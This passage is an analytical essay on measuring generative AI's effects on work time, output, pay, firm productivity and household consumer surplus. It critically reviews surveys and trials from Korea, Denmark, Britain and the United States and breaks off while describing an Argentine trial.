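A trial on a set task can accurately measure AI's effect on that task without showing its effect on the whole job. The researchers choose the task, supply the materials and decide when the work is finished. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their trial leaves out the vague requests, colleagues' comments and changes of plan that are common in real design projects. Participants also don't have to notice that a task would suit AI, which Dillon and colleagues consider a large part of the difference between the laboratory and the office. In their own data, Copilot users seemed to finish documents somewhat faster, but the gain was far smaller than in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and could have been zero.

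The overall time saved also depends on how much of the job the task takes up. If a designer spends four hours a week on edits like Figma's and saves 17% of that time, the gain is about 41 minutes, or 1.7% of a 40-hour week. The 17% comes from the trial, but the hours spent on such edits have to come from another source.

A trial can also compare the tool with the wrong alternative. Figma's figures imply that product managers needed about 65 minutes for the three tasks by hand and 42 with the tool, a saving of 35%. In most companies, though, a product manager without the tool would ask a designer to make the edits, which would take the designer about 44 minutes. Compared with that, the tool saves the company about two minutes of work, and perhaps a few days of waiting for the designer to be free.

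## From time saved to output, pay and profit

Suppose a chatbot saves an office worker two hours in a 40-hour week. Her employer's gain depends on how she uses them. If she spends them on work as valuable as the rest of her week's, output rises by 5%. If the only extra work available is worth half as much, output rises by 2.5%. If she takes longer lunches, she is better off, but her output stays the same, and so does her recorded productivity, because the payroll still shows 40 hours.

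One formula covers all of these cases:

output gain = s × f × v

Here, s is the share of working hours saved, f is the share of the saved time that goes back into work, and v is the value of an hour of that work relative to an average hour of the week. For Ruth, the letter-writer at the water company, s is a little under 3%, f is 1/3 and v is 1, so her output rises by 1%.

For most people v is probably below one, because they do the important jobs first and spend the spare hours on tasks they had left undone. It can be above one, for instance if a salesman spends less time on paperwork and more with customers.

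Recorded productivity also depends on where the worker rests. If she goes home two hours early and her employer pays her for 38 hours, output per hour rises by 5.3%, but if she rests at her desk for those two hours, it doesn't change.

### Slack at work in Korea

The best evidence for slack comes from an online survey of 5,512 workers that Suh and Oh ran for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. They asked people how many hours they spent at work and how many of those they actually worked. For each main task, they also asked how generative AI had changed the time it took and how much people now produced, taking output before AI as 100. People who had used AI in the past week worked 3.8% less because of it. Across all workers, including non-users, the reduction was 1.4%.

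Among users, the correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008. When Suh and Oh compared users with similar jobs and backgrounds, each extra percentage point of time saved went with 0.000 points of extra output (standard error 0.162). If people had refilled all the saved time with equally valuable work, that figure should have been about 1, far outside the margin of error.

This is weaker evidence of slack than it looks, because the survey could show no correlation between time saved and output even if AI had raised output. Random errors in people's estimates of time saved pull the correlation towards zero. Some people also take the gain as time and others as output. A clerk who writes the usual ten reports in less time will say they saved time but produced nothing extra, while one who writes twelve in the usual time will say the opposite. AI has made both clerks faster, but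 a sample of such clerks would show no positive correlation.

Thirty-six percent of users said their output had fallen since they started using AI. Two-fifths of them said this was because they weren't used to the tools yet. The 36% figure is so high that some respondents may have misread the question.

Changes in how people divide their time at work are more direct evidence. The share of their time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. For someone who is at work for 40 hours a week and actually works for 35, that is 31 more minutes of leisure a week, while a 3.8% time saving is 80 minutes. On these figures, leisure takes up about two-fifths of the time saved. That is a substantial share but less than half, so Suh and Oh go too far when they conclude that workers take the gains primarily as leisure.

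Their explanation of why anyone would do so is convincing, though. A salaried worker with a fixed quota earns nothing extra for exceeding it, and values rest. Among users whose output had changed by the same amount, those who saved more time were more satisfied with their work. The effect is small. A time saving of 3.8% goes with a rise in satisfaction of about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

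### What Danish workers do with the time

Danish workers give a very different account. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accountants, teachers, office clerks and software developers. They asked the chatbot users who had saved time what they did with that time, allowing more than one answer.

| Use of the saved time | Share of users who saved time |
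|---|---|
| Other tasks | 85% |
| More of the same task | 29% |
| Breaks | 7% |
| Leisure | 6% |

Danes may slack less than Koreans, but the questions also differ. The Danish respondents had to admit to slacking in a survey sent through the national statistics office, while the Korean respondents only gave two totals, and the researchers subtracted one from the other. Social desirability bias would therefore lower the Danish figures much more than the Korean one. The Danish table also counts people rather than minutes, so someone who moved ten minutes to another task and took twenty minutes off could truthfully tick "other tasks".

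Some of those other tasks exist only because of AI. In workplaces that promote chatbots, about 17% of users have taken on entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8% in workplaces that do nothing to promote them. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted the AI-related tasks by their descriptions. About 42% involve generating content or ideas, 35% involve checking AI's output or making sure its use follows the rules, and 26% involve fitting AI into the way the workplace runs. Many teachers mention detecting AI-written homework, and 10% of teachers who have *never* used a chatbot at work report extra work because of AI.

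Pupils don't learn more when their teacher spends an evening looking for signs of ChatGPT. Checking and rule-writing may be necessary, but an hour of either probably adds less to output than an hour of the work it replaces. The Danish answers therefore suggest both that workers put most of the saved time back into work and that v is below one.

### Earnings records

If workers produce more, some of the gain might reach them as higher pay. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this by linking answers from their survey to monthly government records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. The comparison group was people in the same occupations who hadn't used chatbots at work and whose employers didn't encourage it.

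After allowing for occupation, age, sex and experience, chatbot users earn more than non-users, by about 9% if their employers encourage chatbot use and 4% if they don't. In the records, this whole difference already existed before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so ChatGPT did not cause it. Since then, the difference has not grown beyond its earlier trend.

Even the people who should have gained most show no effect on earnings. They include daily users, people who say they save more than an hour a day, and people whose workplaces offer encouragement, training and a company chatbot together. There is also no effect in any of the 11 occupations, including teachers, whose pay follows collective agreements, and software developers, who negotiate their own. Workplaces that encourage chatbots haven't changed their total hours by more than 2% relative to workplaces that don't.

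The exception is that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation since ChatGPT's release, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of Danish workers in general. Part of that difference is probably what people gain from changing jobs with or without a chatbot, because the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in their occupation. Moving may also have led people to use chatbots, if they are especially useful to someone new to an occupation.

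The average user in the survey reports saving about 3% of working hours. Pass-through is the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. The earnings records can rule out only a high pass-through. The table shows how much a 3% gain would raise pay at different pass-through rates. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), the first version of the Danish study, cites the Swedish rate and the range for firms from earlier research as comparisons.

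| Pass-through | Rise in pay | Would a 2% limit rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as in a simple model of a competitive labour market | 3% | Yes |
| 26%, for gains specific to a worker in Sweden | 0.8% | No |
| 5% to 15%, for gains shared by a whole firm | 0.15% to 0.45% | No |
| 3% to 7%, from Danish chatbot users' own answers | 0.1% to 0.2% | No |

The lowest estimate comes from workers' own reports rather than earnings records. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether and by how much chatbots had affected their earnings, then compared the answers with the time the same workers said they saved. They estimated that about 7% of the productivity gain reached workers' pay where employers encouraged chatbot use, and 3% elsewhere. They warn that the earnings records aren't precise enough to confirm either figure. At 7%, a worker on $60,000 who becomes 3% more productive would get a raise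 of $126 a year.

In the Danish figures, pass-through to pay is higher where employers push the tools. The simple competitive model predicts the opposite. In that model, a worker whose own skill with a chatbot makes her more productive can take that skill to a rival firm, so her employer has to pay for it, but she can't take a gain that comes from her employer's investment. A plausible reason for the Danish pattern is that people can't bargain over a gain they have hidden from their boss. Others may accept the same pay for easier work.

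Workers may also have overestimated the time they save. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this is the full explanation, since the same workers recognise that their pay hasn't changed. I think this is a weak defence of the time estimates, because people can check their pay on a payslip but have no comparable record of how long a report would have taken without AI.

### Minutes saved and work passed on

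Two British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, both in the last three months of 2024, seem to contradict each other. The Government Digital Service ran the larger one with 20,000 government employees. Users estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or almost 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences for its trial. Most of its users were satisfied, but the department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

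Both findings can be true, because the first is about s and the second is about all three factors together. The first also relies on users' own estimates, which tend to be too high. The second is weaker than some headlines suggested, because the department had collected little data on productivity, so its failure to find evidence of an effect doesn't show that there was none. When it compared users with non-users on a few tasks, users made slides faster, but the slides were worse, and users were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel.

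Bad slides take up other people's time. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 American desk workers by the coaching company BetterUp and a Stanford research group, 40% had received AI-generated work in the past month that looked finished but wasn't good enough to use. They estimated that each case took almost two hours to deal with. At that rate, the office in Lijo's example would lose time overall, despite the 18-minute saving, if the tool added more than about 15 bad documents in every hundred. The sender would still report the same time saving in a survey.

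Those two hours are self-reported too, and people annoyed with a colleague may overestimate them. Recipients also can't always tell whether AI or a careless person wrote something. But users' own estimates clearly overstate the net time saved, because hardly anyone subtracts the time a colleague loses.

Users can also create extra work for themselves. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 American workers, described in Fortune, people who used up to three AI tools said they had become more productive. Reported productivity dropped sharply among those who used four or more, many of whom complained of brain fog or more small mistakes.

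### What executives see

Executives can see better than their staff whether saved time leads to more sales. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Three of the four surveys are central bank panels. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them, which keeps out impostors who answer for the money.

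About 69% of the firms use some form of AI, but 89% of executives say it has had no effect on sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% say it has had no effect on the number of staff. The average productivity gain is 0.29%.

That average depends on the answer options. Executives could choose a large increase or decrease (more than 5%), a small one (less than 5%) or no effect, and the researchers counted these as 7.5%, 2.5% and 0%. An executive whose firm has gained 0.5% over three years will hardly notice and will probably choose "no effect", though a gain of several percent would be harder to miss. If every firm that reported no effect had gained 0.5%, the true average would be about 0.7%.

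The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain so far, and to cut employment by 0.7%. A firm can also use saved time to produce the same output with fewer people. British executives who expect cuts say that about two-thirds will come from hiring less. Yotzov and colleagues show that the executives in their panels are good at forecasting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. That is reassuring about their AI forecasts, but firms can check a sales forecast against their accounts, which don't show how much of their sales AI caused.

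A second survey tests executives' answers against each other. In late 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and at Duke University surveyed 734 American financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) gives early results from the 603 who belong to a standing panel. For the full sample, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, compare two measures of the same gain. One is the executive's direct answer about how much AI has changed output per worker. The other combines separate answers about revenue and staff:

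implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

Finance chiefs report productivity gains of about 1.7% at firms with fewer than 500 employees and 2.1% at larger ones. Their own revenue figures imply a gain of 0.6% for 2025, about a third as much.

Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue is late because staff are still learning and experimenting, and customers haven't yet paid for the improvements. They point out that the gains reported for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026, which average 1.8%. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same finance chiefs, who would also expect revenue to catch up if they had overestimated the gains.

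Executives who invested in AI to improve products or reach more customers gave answers that imply larger gains. Investing to cut labour costs had no clear link to the size of the gains. This fits the formula, because an hour saved on paperwork brings in revenue only if someone uses it to make or sell something.

Profit is harder to track, since the outcomes that Baslandze and colleagues chart include revenue and costs but not profit. The median small firm expected to spend only $357 per employee on AI in 2026. If an hour of work is worth $30, about 14 minutes of extra useful work a week would cover that cost. If little of the benefit passed through to pay, the firm would keep most of any further gain, unless competition forced it to lower its prices.

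### National productivity

American productivity has picked up since ChatGPT appeared. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports that output per hour grew by 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by 2.16% a year from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2025. Total growth over the later period was 1.89 percentage points higher than it would have been at the 2015–2019 rate.

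This can be compared directly with the time savings that workers report, about 2% of all working hours, only if every reported minute was really saved and went into equally valuable work. The Korean and Danish surveys make that very unlikely. Productivity also changes for many other reasons.

Comparing industries is a better test. According to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, the same St. Louis Fed analysis found that industries whose workers reported one percentage point more time saved had productivity growth 2.7 points higher, relative to their pre-pandemic trend. The correlation was 0.32, so differences in time savings account for about a tenth of the differences in growth.

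Bick and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that AI caused the growth. The size of the effect is one reason for doubt, since an industry that saves an extra 1% of its hours and refills them with equally valuable work should produce about 1% more, not 2.7%. The gain could be larger if AI improved quality or made new products possible, or if workers underestimated the time they saved. A simpler explanation is that the industries where people use AI most, such as software and professional services, were speeding up for other reasons. They may also have had more money to spend on new tools. Some of the growth also dates from early 2023, when few workers had started using chatbots.

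### Why the gains fade on the way

Small gains explain most of the gap between what users report and what the records show. If, for illustration, two-thirds of the 2.17% of hours that American workers report saving is real, half of that time goes back into work, and the work is worth three-quarters as much as an average hour, output rises by 0.5%. That is close to what the finance chiefs' revenue figures imply. At a pass-through of 7%, pay rises by 0.04%, or about $23 a year on a salary of $60,000, which is too little for any study of earnings to detect. Other fractions would change these results, but none of those used here is extreme.

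Slow reorganisation is harder to judge as an explanation. The Danish evidence counts somewhat against it, since even workplaces that combined encouragement, training and a company chatbot showed no change in pay or employment. But those measures aren't the same as redesigning how an office works, and two years is short compared with the decade or more that earlier technologies took. The new Danish tasks that involve fitting AI into the workplace are what one would expect at the start of a reorganisation. If this explanation is right, the same firms' gains should grow even if their AI tools stop improving.

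Statistics miss some gains. If a law firm drafts contracts in half the time and competition makes it halve its fee, its clients gain, but its revenue per lawyer may not rise. Finance chiefs who judge by revenue would see no gain, and national statisticians would see it only if they recorded the lower price for the same contract. This could explain part of the difference between reported and implied gains, but it can't explain why pay hasn't changed.

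Economists at the St. Louis Fed point out that time savings also don't raise measured productivity when workers use them for leisure on the job. If the Korean figures are typical, workers spend about two-fifths of the time saved this way. That share is far too small to explain why nine in ten executives see no effect, so leisure is probably a secondary reason.

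## Measuring benefits outside paid work

About two-thirds of messages from personal ChatGPT accounts have nothing to do with work, so payroll and company accounts don't record any benefit from them. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of what a country produces, also misses most of that benefit, because people don't pay for free chatbots and rarely sell what they make with them. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) gives the example of a parent who used to pay a tutor $40 for an algebra lesson and now uses a free chatbot. Recorded spending on tutoring falls by $40, even if the child learns just as much.

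Economists have tried to measure the benefits of generative AI outside paid work by asking people how much money they would want in return for giving the tool up, and by observing how people spend their time once they have it.

### What people would accept to give it up

Consumer surplus is the most a person would pay for something minus its price. A subscriber who would pay up to $60 a month for a $20 chatbot has a monthly surplus of $40. For a free chatbot, the surplus is its whole value. Willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up a tool for a stated time, is another measure of surplus. As Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains, people who give up a paid tool also save its price. If the subscriber gives up the chatbot for a month, they lose $60 of value but save $20, so they need $40 to be no worse off.

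Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, proposed measuring such benefits with very large online surveys. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to AI in *What is Generative AI Worth?*. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person answered yes or no to one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500.

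A single yes or no reveals little about one person, but plotting the share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve. Collis gives the figures from an earlier survey in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*.

| Payment offered for one month | Share who would keep AI |
|---|---|
| $400 | 12.2% |
| $150 | 27.5% |
| $55 | 28.4% |
| $20 | 42.1% |
| $7 | 46.5% |
| $3 | 50.6% |
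| $1 | 55.9% |

The median user would give up AI for about $3. The mean is the area under the curve, and joining these points with straight lines gives $98, the figure Collis reports. About half of that area lies between $150 and $400, a range of offers most users would accept.

Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate for the United States follows from the mean:

82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months ≈ $97 billion a year

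The estimate is for 2024, when the main AI companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since repeated the survey and used newer counts of users.

| Valuation from | Mean per month | Median per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98.00 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |

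Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $19 billion from new users and the rest from the two combined. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, but only because there were more users, as the average valuation had fallen slightly since March.

The date of the first estimate is doubtful. Collis dates the $98 to the end of 2024, while the 2026 paper gives the same mean for July 2025. The paper also mentions a small survey from December 2024 with a median of $0.52. If the later date is right, the $97 billion combines 2024's users with 2025's valuations and is probably too high for 2024.

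Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025), an economics blog, calculates that the $97 billion consumer surplus is about 0.33% of American GDP, but warns that the two measure different things. GDP counts what people spend, while consumer surplus counts what they would have been willing to spend beyond that. A fair comparison with the film industry, for example, would have to include the surplus of everyone who would have paid more than the ticket price.

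### How far to trust the answers

In the March survey, 12% of users refused to give up every AI tool for a month even for $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count these users at $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean. If they would have required $1,000, the mean would be about $185. If they refused because they disliked the question, leaving them out would lower the mean to about $73. The national total therefore depends heavily on how one interprets these refusals. Valuing every user at the median instead would give $16 billion a year. The mean is the right figure for a national total, but it is a poor guide to the typical user, who would accept less than $12.

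The payments were also hypothetical. Respondents could refuse $500 without giving up real money, which could inflate their answers. But hypothetical answers can also be too low. Collis reports that when people stood to be paid for giving up Facebook, their valuations were 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. Nobody has published the same comparison for chatbots, so the size and even the direction of the error are unknown.

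Answers also depend on what people imagine using instead. The question sensibly removes all chatbots at once, because someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini and would ask for very little compensation. But search engines remain, and many now show AI summaries. Respondents who didn't think of those summaries as AI would have undervalued what they were giving up.

Money means more to people who have less of it. A student short of rent might take $50 to give up a tool she uses every day, while a wealthy retiree might refuse $200 to give up one he opens twice a month. Adding up dollars would count the retiree's benefit as larger. This distortion seems to matter little here, since income was only weakly related to people's answers.

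The total is also too small for two other reasons. The count of users stops at age 64, although Pew found that 23% of older adults use chatbots. Multiplying by twelve also assumes that a year without AI is only twelve times as bad as a month without it, but many people could put off a difficult letter for a month and not for a year.

Nearly half of the respondents (48.6%) used AI for their jobs, so the $172 billion surplus isn't purely a private benefit. Workers may value a tool because it makes the day easier, but much of what they produce with it belongs to their employer. GDP already includes the part of that output the employer sells, so adding the whole surplus to GDP could count some of it twice.

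METR ran into the same problem when it surveyed technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR calls this weak evidence. It didn't know people's salaries, so it had a language model estimate them from each person's employer and location, and some respondents offered more than 100% of their estimated pay. Someone who doubles their output with AI but earns the same salary also has little reason to pay for the tool. METR suggests asking employers instead, and actually taking away some respondents' access for a month.

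### Watching what households do

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses browsing records rather than survey answers. The records come from Comscore, a company that measures web audiences. Volunteers let Comscore record which websites they visit on their home computers and for how long, in return for free software or similar rewards. The data cover over 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024, and the main estimates use 42,886 of them.

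The researchers had a language model sort the 160,000 most visited websites by purpose. Productive sites are for unpaid tasks such as shopping, schoolwork, job hunting and looking things up. Google and Amazon count as productive, Facebook and ESPN as leisure, and YouTube as mixed.

Simply comparing households that took up ChatGPT with those that didn't would be misleading. Someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but ChatGPT didn't cause the extra job hunting. Blank and colleagues therefore needed what economists call an instrument, something that made households more likely to adopt ChatGPT without affecting their later browsing in any other way.

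Their instrument is the household's exposure, which they calculated from its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed:

Eᵢ = Σⱼ φᵢⱼ · 1[eⱼ ≥ 4]

Here φᵢⱼ is the share of household i's browsing time that went to website j. The language model listed five main activities for each site, and eⱼ is the number of these that ChatGPT could do or help with. The last term is 1 if eⱼ is at least four and 0 otherwise. Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet and the job site Indeed have a value of 1. The average household spent about 11% of its browsing time on such sites.

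In a randomised trial, the offer of a licence makes some people more likely to use a tool. Exposure does the same job here, and the arithmetic is the same. Blank and colleagues compared households of the same age group, income group and metropolitan area. Where exposure was about 2.7 times as high (one unit on a logarithmic scale), households were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing had also grown about 2.9% more since 2022, while their productive browsing had grown no more. If ChatGPT is the only reason exposure matters, the extra adopters must account for all of the extra leisure:

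0.029 / 0.019 ≈ 1.5

This estimate is also on a logarithmic scale, and e^1.5 is about 4.5. On these figures, taking up ChatGPT multiplied a household's leisure browsing by about 4.5 and its total browsing by about 3.5, and left its productive browsing unchanged. Leisure's share of browsing time rose by 31 percentage points.

Blank and colleagues also looked at the half-hours in which people visited ChatGPT. Productive sites took up 80% of browsing then, 25 points more than among similar households that never used ChatGPT. School platforms, writing tools and job sites were unusually common. This supports the idea that people use ChatGPT mainly to get things done and that the extra leisure comes from somewhere else.

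### From browsing time to efficiency

Browsing records show how long people spent on a task but not what they achieved, so Blank and colleagues use a model of how households divide their time. They first estimate what people do when they spend longer online for an unrelated reason, in this case rain. When total browsing rises by 10%, leisure browsing rises by about 13.7% and productive browsing by 9.3%, or about 0.68 times as much. Schubert's own account of the study, *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* (Augmented Returns), compares this to people with spare time, who prefer Netflix to chores but do a little more of both.

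Given the rise in leisure browsing, productive browsing should have risen to about 2.8 times its old level. It didn't rise at all. The model attributes the shortfall to people getting through productive tasks faster:

(1 − η) · ln(1 + δ) = 0.678 × 1.512 − 0.011 ≈ 1.01

δ is the gain in efficiency, and η reflects how quickly extra chores lose their value. The right side corresponds to a gain of about 176%. If ChatGPT also makes leisure browsing more efficient, by up to half as much, the figure can fall to 76%. Those are the ends of the researchers' preferred range, but other assumptions they consider give anything from about 1% to 176%.

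These percentages are "scaled" gains, which include the factor 1 − η, rather than gains in speed. Under the preferred assumptions η is 0.84, so making a chore twice as fast would cut the time people spend on it by only about 11%. Productive browsing was 64% below the level the model predicts without any gain. To produce a cut that large, ChatGPT would have to make productive tasks about 500 times as fast (nine doublings). Under the assumptions behind the 76%, the tasks would still have to be about 32 times as fast. Blank and colleagues' own example of a dramatic saving is fixing a leaking tap, where two minutes with ChatGPT replace 20 to 30 minutes of forums and videos, a factor of 10 to 15.

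The average gain is larger than the gain in the best example, which suggests that something in the calculation is wrong. The most likely source of the error is the 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing, which has a 95% confidence interval from 1.1-fold to more than 18-fold. Productive browsing is described as unchanged, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of almost two-thirds to a near tripling.

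Leaving out phone use could also inflate the estimate, because a household that uses ChatGPT only on a phone counts as a non-adopter. If exposure raised the true adoption rate by 3.8 points instead of 1.9, the rise in leisure browsing would be about 2.1-fold. Some of the extra leisure may also have replaced time on phones or watching television. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* reports that the researchers discourage conclusions about how people spend their unpaid hours overall.

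The instrument may also pick up changes in browsing that ChatGPT didn't cause. Many highly exposed sites are for schoolwork, and 2021 was a year of remote lessons. A household with a teenager who spent 2021 on Quizlet might spend more time on games by 2024 even without a chatbot. Blank and colleagues control for the broad kinds of website each household used, and they find no unusual trends among exposed households in the year before ChatGPT appeared. Both checks help, but neither rules out that a teenager's habits changed later for other reasons.

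The results also changed between drafts. An earlier version of *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, from November 2025 (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2025), measured exposure over a different twelve months and pooled all the quarters after ChatGPT's release. It found that adopters spent less time on productive sites, with no significant change in total browsing. Browsing shifts towards leisure in both drafts, so that finding is more reliable than any estimate of efficiency.

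People's own valuations also suggest that the typical gain is modest. Suppose someone spends ten hours a month on productive tasks online and ChatGPT halves that time. Each of the five saved hours would be worth $2.30 at the median valuation of $11.48, or about $25 at the mean, which is more plausible. Large savings for a minority of users would fit both studies better than doubled efficiency for everyone.

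### Benefits and costs that both methods miss

People who choose to spend more leisure time online are not always better off, although economists' models treat more leisure as a gain when people could have chosen something else. FIAMC's *Turning Off Internet on Your Phone Improves Attention, Mental Health, and Well-Being* describes a randomised trial in which 467 iPhone users blocked mobile internet for two weeks. Their attention, mental health and sense of well-being all improved. The trial didn't involve chatbots, but it is a reason not to count every extra hour on social media as a gain.

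People can keep benefiting from a tool after they start using it less. Angelucci and her co-authors ran a randomised trial of an AI-powered mental health app in Mexico. People used it a lot in the first month and much less afterwards, but the improvement in their mental health lasted because they kept up the practices they had learned. Browsing records would show only the drop in use. Asking people how much money they would need to give up the app could also understate the benefit, because someone who has already learned what it teaches may ask for very little.

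Both methods can also miss bad advice. A person who follows a wrong answer about a tax form may not discover the mistake for a year, if ever. Until then, they will value the chatbot as highly as someone who got a correct answer, and their browsing will look just as efficient.

Both methods also leave out the effect on other people. Blank and colleagues cite several studies that found activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell after ChatGPT appeared. That decline also hurts people who never use a chatbot.

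Lost skill is even harder to measure. Petrova (2026), in *Heavy ChatGPT use linked to intellectual laziness and social isolation*, reports on a small study that connects heavy reliance on ChatGPT with poorer memory and less critical thinking, though people who used it deliberately could become more creative. Such a small study is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, both methods would record the loss of skill as a benefit. A pupil who has ChatGPT do the algebra finishes sooner and has more time for games, which looks like a gain in efficiency. An adult who can no longer write a difficult letter alone would want more money to give the chatbot up, which would raise the estimated consumer surplus.

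## Which groups of workers gain most

Surveys and trials seem to disagree about which workers gain most from AI. In surveys, graduates, high earners and managers report saving the most time. In most trials, novices and less educated people improve most. Both can be right, because a group's gain is a product:

G = a × h × γ

G is the share of its working hours that the whole group saves. The adoption rate a is the share of the group that uses AI, h is the share of working hours those users spend with it, and γ is the gain per hour of use. In the Real-Time Population Survey for the second quarter of 2026, a is 39%, h is about 16% and γ is about 0.34. Their product, G, is a little over 2%, the overall saving that workers reported.

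Trials that give everyone the same task and a chatbot mostly measure γ, the gain per hour of use. Surveys mostly measure a and h, which describe how much people use AI, and rely on people's own estimates of γ, which tend to be too high. A group that gains the most per hour can still gain the least overall if it uses AI less than other groups.

### A few workers save most of the hours

Lazer and colleagues at Northeastern University ran the largest survey of who saves time. Between June 21 and August 11, 2026, they questioned 38,375 American adults online, of whom 20,275 had jobs, including part-time and gig work. The sample was opt-in, with quotas in each state for race, age and sex. They also weighted the answers by education and whether people live in cities, suburbs or the countryside.

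Lazer and colleagues count people as AI users if they use it for work at least once a month, which 45% of workers do. A third of all workers use it that often and say it saves them at least an hour a week. Only 9% say it saves them eight hours or more, but those workers account for more than half of all the hours saved. Half of the hours go to 8% of workers. When they value each hour by the worker's household income, the top 10% of workers have 68% of the total value. That figure is rough because household income can include a spouse's earnings, so a low-paid worker married to a high earner would be counted as having very valuable hours.

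| Workers | Save at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 59% |
| High school graduates | 20% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 54% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 19% |
| Men | 38% |
| Women | 27% |
| Ages 18 to 24 | 25% |
| Ages 25 to 44 | 39% |
| Ages 45 to 64 | 28% |
| Information and technology | 74% |
| Banking and finance | 54% |
| Professional services | 50% |
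| Health care and social assistance | 26% |
| Hospitality and service | 20% |

The adoption rate of 45% fits well with Gallup's figures for August, when 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 32% a few times a week. The number of people saving a whole working day is harder to believe. In the Census Bureau's survey in March, 15% of that week's AI users, or about 6% of all workers, saved more than four hours. Northeastern's figure for eight hours or more is 50% higher. Volunteers for online surveys may be more enthusiastic about AI than the workforce as a whole, and a few careless answers can change the results a lot when 8% of people account for half the total. Most workers save little or nothing in every survey, so the savings are certainly concentrated, but perhaps slightly less than Northeastern's figures suggest.

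The education and income gaps don't seem to come from the opt-in sample, since a poll that used a probability-based panel also found that college graduates and people earning six figures account for much of the AI use at work. Ipsos ran that poll in June for the Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, and NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) describes it.

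### How much of the education gap comes from use

Among workers with a graduate degree, 74% use AI for work at least monthly and 59% save at least an hour a week. Among high school graduates, the figures are 30% and 20%. So about 80% of graduate-degree users save time (59 ÷ 74), compared with about 67% of high school users (20 ÷ 30). If high school graduates used AI as often as people with graduate degrees and the same 67% of users saved time, the share saving time would be

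0.74 × 0.67 ≈ 0.49

That would raise their figure from 20% to 49%, so about 29 points of the 39-point gap between the groups come from differences in use, and the other 10 from differences among users.

How much of the 39-point gap comes from differences in AI use depends on the order of the calculation. If AI users with a high school education became as likely to save time as those with graduate degrees, but no more high school-educated workers used AI, the share of these workers who save time would rise only from 20% to 24%. Differences in use would then account for the other 35 points. In either order, they account for most of the gap.

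The calculation behind the 29 points assumes that new users would save time as often as current ones. Many people don't use AI because their jobs have little for it to do, so the 29 points shouldn't be read as a forecast. If new users saved time half as often as current users, the share would rise from 20% to only 35%, closing 15 points of the gap. The calculation also treats a worker who saves one hour the same as one who saves ten, so it can't separate h from γ among users.

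It's unclear whether the education gap in AI use at work is growing. NORC found that in November 2025, 74% of people with a bachelor's degree used AI at work at least occasionally, compared with 38% of those with a high school education or less. The gap was 31 points in April, 20 in August and 36 in November. Habits don't change that fast, so much of this movement is probably sampling error. The trend is clearer at home, where Blank and colleagues found that ChatGPT use on computers spread faster in richer and younger households up to the end of 2024, and that the gap kept widening. If poorer households are more likely to use ChatGPT only on a phone, the true gap is smaller than they measured.

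### Trials in which less educated people gain more

The trial that compares education groups most directly took place in Argentina in late 2025. Gálvez and Lombardi, with Guillermo Cruces and two other economists, recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a degree or other post-secondary course, while the more educated group had completed more than half.

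Participants received an invented email from their boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or a home appliance shop. They had to work out the cause from a report with text, a table and a chart, then write back with a solution. A random half had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. Participants could earn up to about $18 in supermarket gift cards for good answers.

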